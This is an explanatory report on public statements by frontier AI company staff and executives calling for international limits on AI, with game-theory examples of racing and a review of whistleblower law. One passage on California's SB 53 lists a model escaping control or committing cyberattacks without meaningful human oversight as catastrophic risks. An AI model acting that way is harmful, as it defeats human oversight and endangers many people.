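# AI company staff and executives who call for international limits on AI

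## What is being asked for, and who is asking

Since 2023, current and former staff of frontier AI companies have signed a series of public statements asking governments to restrain the development of the most advanced AI systems. Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and a handful of others. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for more than the 2023 statement did, but less than much of the press coverage suggested.

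If AI company staff and executives think their work is dangerous, they could stop doing it, and the chief executives among them could tell a whole company to stop. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made this point in June 2026, after Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of pausing AI development. Outlook Business quoted him as replying, "you want the government to save us from... you." The usual answer is that no company can safely slow down by itself. The strength of that answer depends on what the signers want governments to do, and they have wanted quite different things.

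### A scale of requests

It helps to sort the requests by how much would change if a government simply agreed. From weakest to strongest:

1. A warning. The signers name a danger and demand nothing in particular. In 2023 they wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government could agree with every word and do nothing.
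2. Tools that would make a slowdown possible. The July 2026 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Once the tools exist, somebody still has to decide to use them.
3. A voluntary pledge. A company makes a promise that it can break without breaking the law. Six AI and chip companies signed one in September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed.
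4. A political agreement. Governments commit themselves jointly, though not necessarily with the legal force of a treaty. Signers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments in September 2025 to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that is off limits whatever its benefits.
5. A legally binding prohibition. The law forbids the activity. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, want this for superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

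Requests don't always fit a single step. The Red Lines signers also wanted "robust enforcement mechanisms", which moves their request some way towards a binding limit, meaning a restriction that a company or state is legally obliged to keep. A binding limit can be much milder than a prohibition. For example, a law could make every company wait for an outside safety review before its next training run without permanently forbidding anything.

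Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems building their more capable successors. *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 Anthropic text that provoked Sacks, reserved the term for the complete version, where a system designs and develops its successor with no human help, and said that nobody had reached that point yet. Anthropic's own model, Claude, was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. By September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was using the term more loosely, for something already "starting to happen" across the industry.

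A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities across companies without stopping it. The difference matters a great deal to some signers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation that would include speed limits. His support for a binding limit is therefore consistent with his rejection of a pause.

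The July signers asked for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for an immediate one. Headlines such as ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) can give the wrong impression. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". In its June text, Anthropic likewise wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", but did not propose using it yet. Even the prohibition in the superintelligence statement would leave existing AI tools alone and could be lifted under stated conditions.

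Some signatories want more than the text they signed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment to the July statement: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." A joint statement signed by a thousand people contains only what all of them could accept, so it is a poor guide to what the most worried of them would ask for.

### The signers

Some insiders risk more than others by signing, since employers can sideline or dismiss current staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the July list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), recorded 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones on the day of the launch. Nearly a quarter of signers therefore kept their names off the public list, presumably in many cases because of what an employer might think, though the list gives no reasons. Those who left comments did so as individuals, not on behalf of their companies.

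Staff also have money at stake. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, counted many "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires" among the employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a real slowdown could shrink those fortunes. A signature is better evidence of belief when the signer stands to lose something by it. But signing in July may have carried little risk at work, since agreeing with the boss in public is not usually dangerous. Amodei signed too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

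Two chief scientists, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta, signed in July. Senior researchers like them have a say in what their companies train and see models before the public does. They probably have less to fear from being fired, since a competitor would hire them. Their influence also makes Sacks's question harder for them to answer than it is for a junior engineer.

Personal alarm is even harder to separate from company policy when the speaker is a cofounder. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, co-wrote the June text and then went on CNN, where he compared the industry to a car in which he had a gas pedal but no brake (Quartz, 2026).

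Chief executives are the only signers who can order a frontier company to slow down, subject to their boards and investors. They may also have the most to gain from rules that bind everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slower progress. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader, which is why critics allege regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it regulates. A chief executive who would benefit from a slowdown can also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous.

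Former staff no longer draw a company salary, so they can speak more freely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But in this field, what former staff know goes out of date within months.

People also move between these groups. John Schulman signed the 2023 warning as a cofounder of OpenAI and the 2026 statement as chief scientist of a competitor, Thinking Machines. Some people who were outside experts at the time of one text were company insiders by the next. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed in 2023 as Berkeley professors, but by July 2026 Dragan was a vice president at Google and Song was one at Meta.

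### Why insiders say they cannot slow alone

The July signers wrote that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". People often confuse two possible meanings of this. One is that slowing would hurt the company, because customers, investors and researchers would move to a rival. The other is that slowing would do no good, because the rival would build the dangerous system anyway.

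When Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Fortune (2026) reported. In the June text, Anthropic conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but argued that this would mostly change which lab was in the lead. It added that everyone might be less safe than before if the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime.

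An AI company accused of hypocrisy for not slowing down has a much better excuse if slowing down would achieve nothing than if it would only lose the company money, because the company could choose to accept that loss.

Economists have started to put rough numbers on this. Gan models three labs racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. In the main scenario, they get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that binds all three, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. These figures come from assumptions chosen to illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way. So in this model, restraint by one company helps, though much less than a common rule, and Kaplan's "wouldn't actually help anyone" is too strong.

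An AI company can take some useful steps alone. Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. He saw coordination as necessary only for common standards and limits on speed.

### A two-company example

Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. The invented numbers below represent everything a company cares about, including its share of any disaster, and higher is better.

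| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better by 1 either way, so A races. B reasons the same way, so they get 2 each, although both would have gotten 3 by slowing together.

Now suppose that a government takes 2 from any company that races.

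| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A now prefers to slow whether B slows (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0). Both companies therefore slow purely out of self-interest, and neither incurs the penalty. In its simplest form, the insiders' reply to Sacks is that, on these numbers, a company acts sensibly in asking for the penalty, even if it races every day until the penalty takes effect.

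It rests on some large assumptions, the most basic being that somebody can enforce the penalty. A promise without a penalty doesn't change the first table. Gan criticizes the White House Accord on these grounds, arguing that each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

The government must also be able to detect racing. If it catches a racing company only some of the time, the expected penalty shrinks in proportion. Racing is worth an extra 1 and the penalty is 2, so the chance of detection has to be above 50%. That may be hard to achieve. Anthropic itself points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continues while the others stop could take the lead.

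Finally, the rule has to cover every serious competitor. Suppose it applies to A but not to B. A slows down to avoid the penalty while B still races, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. A is worse off than in the unregulated race, where it got 2. American companies and officials fear this outcome with China, where developers of freely downloadable models have been closing the gap.

No court can fine China or the United States, so the most plausible penalty for breaking an agreement between countries is that the other side starts racing again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this with two countries that pay to monitor each other. With the payoffs from the first table, a country that cheats undetected gets 4, one that is caught in time falls back to 2, and one that complies gets 3 minus the cost of monitoring. Compliance then requires at least an even chance of timely detection, and monitoring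 must cost each side no more than 1, or the agreement isn't worth joining. Even when both conditions hold, the two countries may keep racing because each expects the other to.

The case for international limits assumes that slowing together is better than racing together, which someone who thinks the danger is small will reject. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe developers do better in each round than two safe ones. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and it leaves a regulator nothing to fix. Accumulated risk turns it into a dilemma. Over the whole game, two safe players get 59 each, while two unsafe players get 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so racing together is worse once the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent.

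The insiders' argument also runs into trouble if the danger is very high, because companies may then have reason to restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, where a disaster would end the profits of both. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can hold. When the risk is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain themselves without government involvement. A signer who thinks the danger is extreme therefore needs another reason why the companies have not already slowed. One possible reason, from the same paper, is that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead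 before its rival notices.

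## The 2023 extinction statement: chief executives sign a warning without a demand

Two open letters about AI appeared about two months apart in the spring of 2023. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the second, which made no demand. Very few people at those companies had signed the first, which contained one.

### The March letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out in the same month as GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would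 check.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might "at some point" need to limit the growth of the computing power used to create new models. The letter added, "We agree. That point is now."

A pause of this kind would have left existing products on the market. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter neither defines a model's "power" nor explains how anyone would verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute partly answered this two days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which said that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. That is sensible, but people had already signed the letter without that clarification.

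The list had 27,565 signatures by early May and later reached 31,810. Hardly any came from frontier companies. The prominent names include three DeepMind researchers: Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, who was also a cofounder of the institute. In the first weeks, the full list seems to have included about seven DeepMind researchers and engineers, nobody from Anthropic and probably nobody from OpenAI. Fortune (2023) also noted a handful of people who said they worked at Google and Microsoft. Any count of the lesser-known names is unreliable, because somebody had added false signatures before the launch and the institute vouched only for the names at the top.

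Some heads of smaller AI companies did sign the call for a pause, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. Elon Musk also signed, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Musk said in June that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause, according to Fortune (2023). Someone who expects a refusal risks little by asking, so a strong demand is not necessarily better evidence of belief than a weak one.

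The large companies were noncommittal. Anthropic's spokesperson told Kahn it was helpful that people were starting to debate different approaches to safety. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to pausing without government involvement (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). The institute believed that the labs' leaders wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going. Insiders would make the same argument themselves three years later.

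### Altman's objection

At an MIT event on 13 April, Sam Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* also reports his complaints that an earlier draft had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and that the signers had overlooked the safety issues raised by what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. He agreed with the call for caution, but in a quotation carried by Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*, he said he didn't think the letter was "the optimal way to address it".

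The point about nuance has some merit, because a vague prohibition leaves companies guessing about what they may do, while a vague warning does little harm. Setting the limit at GPT-4 also mattered commercially, since a rival with a weaker model could have kept training until it matched GPT-4 while OpenAI paused. The institute said six months was too short for anyone to catch up, although it was answering a question about other countries.

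However, Altman had just told the audience that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". A six-month pause on larger models might therefore have disrupted the company's plans very little. He could have promised to hold off if Google and Anthropic did the same, and then argued about the details, but he did not.

### Twenty-two words

The second text was the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May. The organisers said they wrote it because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who worries alone may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public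 list removes much of that fear.

Many employees signed alongside Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Based on the titles in an October 2024 copy of the list, the signers include at least 29 people from OpenAI, 64 from Google DeepMind and 15 from Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, signed, as did several of Anthropic's cofounders and Microsoft's chief technology officer. According to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), nobody from Meta had signed at the launch. The later copy lists only a couple of Meta employees, neither of them a senior executive.

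Removing the demand helped to bring these people in, but the May statement had only hundreds of signers, while the March letter had tens of thousands. Musk and Steve Wozniak, the two names in most headlines about the March letter, did not sign the May statement. The organisers gained broader support across the industry, including from people with the authority to direct the work they were warning about.

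Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the statement was short because a longer text can bury its main message and "people might object to small details". He hoped that it would prompt others to think about policies. Meyer suggested that the executives signed because the sentence made their technology sound powerful while avoiding any concrete action that might limit their options.

Each explanation is probably true of at least one signatory. Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar signed both the March letter and the extinction statement, so the letter's demand had not put them off. Altman had publicly objected to the details of the March letter, and the extinction statement contained no such details. His signature alone doesn't show whether he disliked the wording of the March demand or the prospect of being paused. What his company was asking governments for at the time helps answer that question.

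### What OpenAI wanted from governments

On 22 May, eight days before the extinction statement, Altman and his cofounders Greg Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed two kinds of international arrangement for systems that would reach that level.

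One proposal was for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to cap the annual growth rate of frontier capability. In 2026, Amodei called the second approach "pacing."

The other was an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would have authority over any AI project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Inspectors could find large projects partly by tracking computing power and energy use. As steps toward such an agency, OpenAI suggested that companies first adopt some of the rules voluntarily and that individual countries then put them into law.

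OpenAI's proposal is much more than a warning. If the agency had real inspectors and a real cap, it would impose a binding limit that could last far longer than six months. OpenAI and the March signers agreed on quite a lot, including outside audits and some limit on growth at the frontier. They disagreed mainly about timing. The March signers wanted restraint to begin immediately, with the next generation of models. OpenAI wrote that the world was "likely to eventually need" an agency, and that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

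OpenAI rejected a complete halt to superintelligence development. It argued that the benefits were too great, and that building superintelligence was getting cheaper every year while more developers were trying. It also said that preventing it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. This argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause by the few companies then able to train the most advanced models.

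The proposal has no date, no threshold and no figure for the annual cap. It was presented as initial thinking, but a month earlier Altman had criticized other people for being vague about where a pause should apply.

He was only a little more specific in the US Senate on 16 May. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. He preferred that to a threshold based on computing power, which would be easier to measure but is only a stand-in for what a model can do. He was reluctant to say which capabilities worried him when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him. He also wanted a new federal agency with the power to issue and revoke the licences.

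### The European exception

Altman spent the following month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. Then Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents about the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. He had obtained them from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

Most of the lobbying took place in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The draft law put strict duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on "high risk" systems. OpenAI argued that general-purpose models should not be classed as high risk by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote in a seven-page paper to officials that September, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose output could pass for human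 work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to choose from.

OpenAI got much of what it had asked for. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave their developers a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at the request of policymakers and still supported the EU's aim of safe AI. Altman had warned in May that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but then withdrew the threat.

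The lobbying is consistent with the extinction statement, since a person can think that GPT-3 is harmless and that some successor might kill everyone. OpenAI's May proposal drew this distinction between present and future systems. The distinction also suited OpenAI, because the rules it welcomed would have applied mostly to systems it had not yet built, while those it resisted applied to products it was selling. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Perrigo, complained that the company boasted about its safety measures and then refused to have them set as a legal minimum.

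### Accusations of self-interest

Before any of the three chief executives had signed anything, critics were asking who would profit. On the day the March letter made the news, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who ran a company selling AI applications, called the idea of governments pausing a technology they don't understand "anti-competitive". Arvind Narayanan of Princeton suspected that the letter would "benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate", because it fed hype about their products and drew attention away from harms already occurring. Both remarks, which Kahn collected, criticised what the letter would do, and neither man accused OpenAI's or Google's leaders of organising it.

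Critics of the May statement could target the executives who had signed it. The linguist Emily Bender, who had also criticised the March letter, wrote that people should worry about real harms done by companies "in the name of 'A.I.'" and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI startup Cohere, thought it absurd to focus the public's attention on extinction.

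In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that their efforts could leave a few companies in control of AI. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but unlike them he had not signed the May statement. Ng said that same month that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

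Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which is hard to reconcile with a plot by big technology companies. That is a good defence of Hinton, and of the many professors on the list who had no AI company to protect, but it is not evidence about Altman's motives.

Altman's earlier proposals were his best answer to critics. According to GeekWire, he told the Senate that oversight should fall most heavily on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. The May proposal would have exempted companies and open-source projects below the threshold from licences and audits, so it would not have affected small developers in 2023.

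But the exemption would have helped less over time. A newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually cross the threshold and need a licence that OpenAI already held. An open-source developer would have an even harder time, since nobody can restrict the deployment of a model that people have already downloaded. LeCun and Ng therefore had reason to worry about the effect of such rules, whatever the executives intended. They also had interests of their own, since LeCun's employer gave its models away and Ng's business built products with AI.

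The European documents fit the accusation less well than they first appear to. A company that wants regulation to keep out competitors should welcome heavy requirements that it can afford and they cannot. OpenAI asked for lighter requirements on general-purpose models, which would also have helped other developers of such models. That looks more like an ordinary attempt to keep costs down. Not everyone who signed in May opposed open models, either. The signatories included Mostaque and researchers from EleutherAI, a group known for releasing its models freely.

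### What the signers took on

Nobody who signed in May promised to slow down, publish safety tests, spend more on safety or support any particular law. The statement does not specify who should make extinction risk a priority, so chief executives and governments could each read it as the other's job. OpenAI's proposal for an agency was a separate document, and the other signers had not endorsed it.

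In May 2023 the leaders of three frontier companies put on record that they took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. After that, they could not dismiss that risk as science fiction without contradicting themselves, and anyone asking them for stricter rules could cite their own warning.

The statement did not commit its signatories to any view about regulation, so Altman could later change his emphasis without contradicting it. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he no longer stressed licences. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", so that the United States could stay ahead.

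## The 2024 staff letters: what employees were allowed to say

OpenAI engineers who signed the extinction statement in 2023 were agreeing with their chief executive, but in 2024 employees of frontier companies twice organised in public to disagree with their employers. In June they asked for the freedom to criticise the companies, and in September they backed a California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Neither letter asked for international limits, but a government that wants to limit AI development needs to know what the companies are doing and often depends on them for that information.

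### What speaking out can cost

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. For an AI researcher, losing money may matter more than losing the job, because much of the pay is equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes the employee's own) in instalments over several years. Researchers who leave early can forfeit equity, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned in September 2026. Staff also sign confidentiality agreements, so anyone who supports a warning with internal details may be sued.

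Retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues have to guess which account is true before deciding whether to raise objections themselves.

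### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had gone further and threatened equity that employees already owned. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company's exit agreement had a non-disparagement clause, which forbade departing staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison 2024). They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

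Companies often offer departing employees severance pay in exchange for silence, and employees can turn it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, instead risked losing nearly $2 million he had already earned when he refused to sign an agreement to stay silent, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Until May 2024, outsiders could not tell whether a former OpenAI employee was keeping quiet because they were content or because a secret contract required it. Former employees' silence before then is therefore very weak evidence that they thought the company was behaving safely.

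Sam Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him calling it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". Vox then found his signature on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. It is not much of a defence that OpenAI never used the clause, because a threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

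On 23 May OpenAI backed down. In a message reported by Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, keeping it only where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

### The right to warn

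Twelve days later, on 4 June, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Only five still worked at those companies. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. Ramana Kumar, who had signed the March 2023 pause letter while at DeepMind, signed this one after leaving.

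Nearly half of the thirteen signers were anonymous, less than two weeks after OpenAI had promised not to take away their equity. In July 2026, when executives also signed, under a quarter withheld their names. Thirteen people are too few for a precise comparison, but the higher share in 2024 is what one would expect if employees were afraid.

They argue that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and dangers that nobody else does. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Until there is effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent them. Whistleblower laws don't help much, because they protect people who report illegal activity and many of the risks come from legal activity.

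The signers asked the companies to commit to four things:

1. To make no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism in which staff can also take their concerns to the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
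4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand is the most contentious because an employee with poor judgement could publish something that helps a competitor or a criminal. The signers accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and employees and employers are likely to disagree about that.

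The signers asked companies for voluntary promises even though they doubted that corporate governance could overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight. But some of these promises are harder to break than a promise to develop AI carefully. For example, a company that has released its former staff from a non-disparagement clause can no longer enforce it against them.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but did not say whether the company accepted the four principles.

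### The SB 1047 letter

By September 2024 the California legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and Governor Gavin Newsom had yet to sign or veto it. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against severe harms and could have been liable if a model caused one. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

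On 9 September more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published a letter supporting California's AI bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number at around 120, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* at 113. The signers warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. Among the signers were Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence; and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI.

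OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation. Google and Meta also wrote letters against it, according to The Markup (2024), though the companies said very little about its whistleblower provisions. Thirty-seven of the signers worked for these three companies at the time: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. They made up about a third of the list, and their signatures are the best evidence of conviction.

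Signing was easier for Anthropic's staff, although sources disagree about where Anthropic stood. Tech.co and the blog Astral Codex Ten list it as a supporter, while Fortune (2024) reported that it declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill. The disagreement is mostly about how to read an August letter in which Dario Amodei judged the amended bill good on balance but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous". Anthropic had helped obtain those amendments, one of which clarified that a company would face punishment only if its model harmed the public. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill, calling the decision a "tough call".

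Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it applied strict standards to the largest models regardless of whether they were used for harmless tasks or in high-risk settings.

The letter therefore failed, but it helps in assessing the insiders' main argument, that no company can slow down alone. SB 1047 would have placed the same duties on all the large American developers at once. A chief executive who believed the argument should have been able to accept these duties, even if they slowed everyone down a little. Altman and Demis Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement sixteen months earlier. OpenAI's complaint about slower innovation does not explain why a shared delay would be a problem.

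A person can reasonably want regulation and still think a particular bill is badly designed. It is also reasonable to object that the duties might have held back American companies without affecting Chinese ones that stayed out of the California market. But that objection would apply to almost any state or national law, so a company that relies on it is in practice promising to accept only rules that don't exist yet.

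Employees had challenged AI companies before. The Markup reports that Google staff did so in 2021, after the company fired the leaders of its Ethical AI team. But the SB 1047 letter seems to be the first in which staff from several frontier companies jointly backed a binding rule that their own employers were fighting. The June letter led up to it, and Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, signed both.

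### What the law protects now

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on AI policy, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law is mainly about transparency. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also adds to the whistleblower protections that California already had for all industries.

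| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people with authority inside the company |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | Any breach of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, or people with authority inside the company |
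| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation | Breaches of EU law in many areas, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal US proposal) | AI company employees | Breaches of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger | The federal government, or people inside the company |

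SB 53's most important advance is that some employees can now report a danger that breaks no law. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the danger must be a catastrophic risk, one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of three ways: a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. An employee who sees a worrying test result can rarely work out how many people the danger might kill.

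It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for handling these risks. Contractors don't count, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers. An earlier version of the bill covered them, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

SB 53 only partly meets the Right to Warn signers' demands. Large developers must now have an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, notes that they must give the employee who made a report monthly updates and send the company's directors quarterly summaries. SB 53 also bans contracts that stop a covered employee from reporting to the authorities, but not contracts that forbid public criticism. It does not explicitly protect someone who warns the public, even when the danger is imminent.

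The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent. The employee can claim damages, and once there is evidence that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have done the same if the employee had not reported anything.

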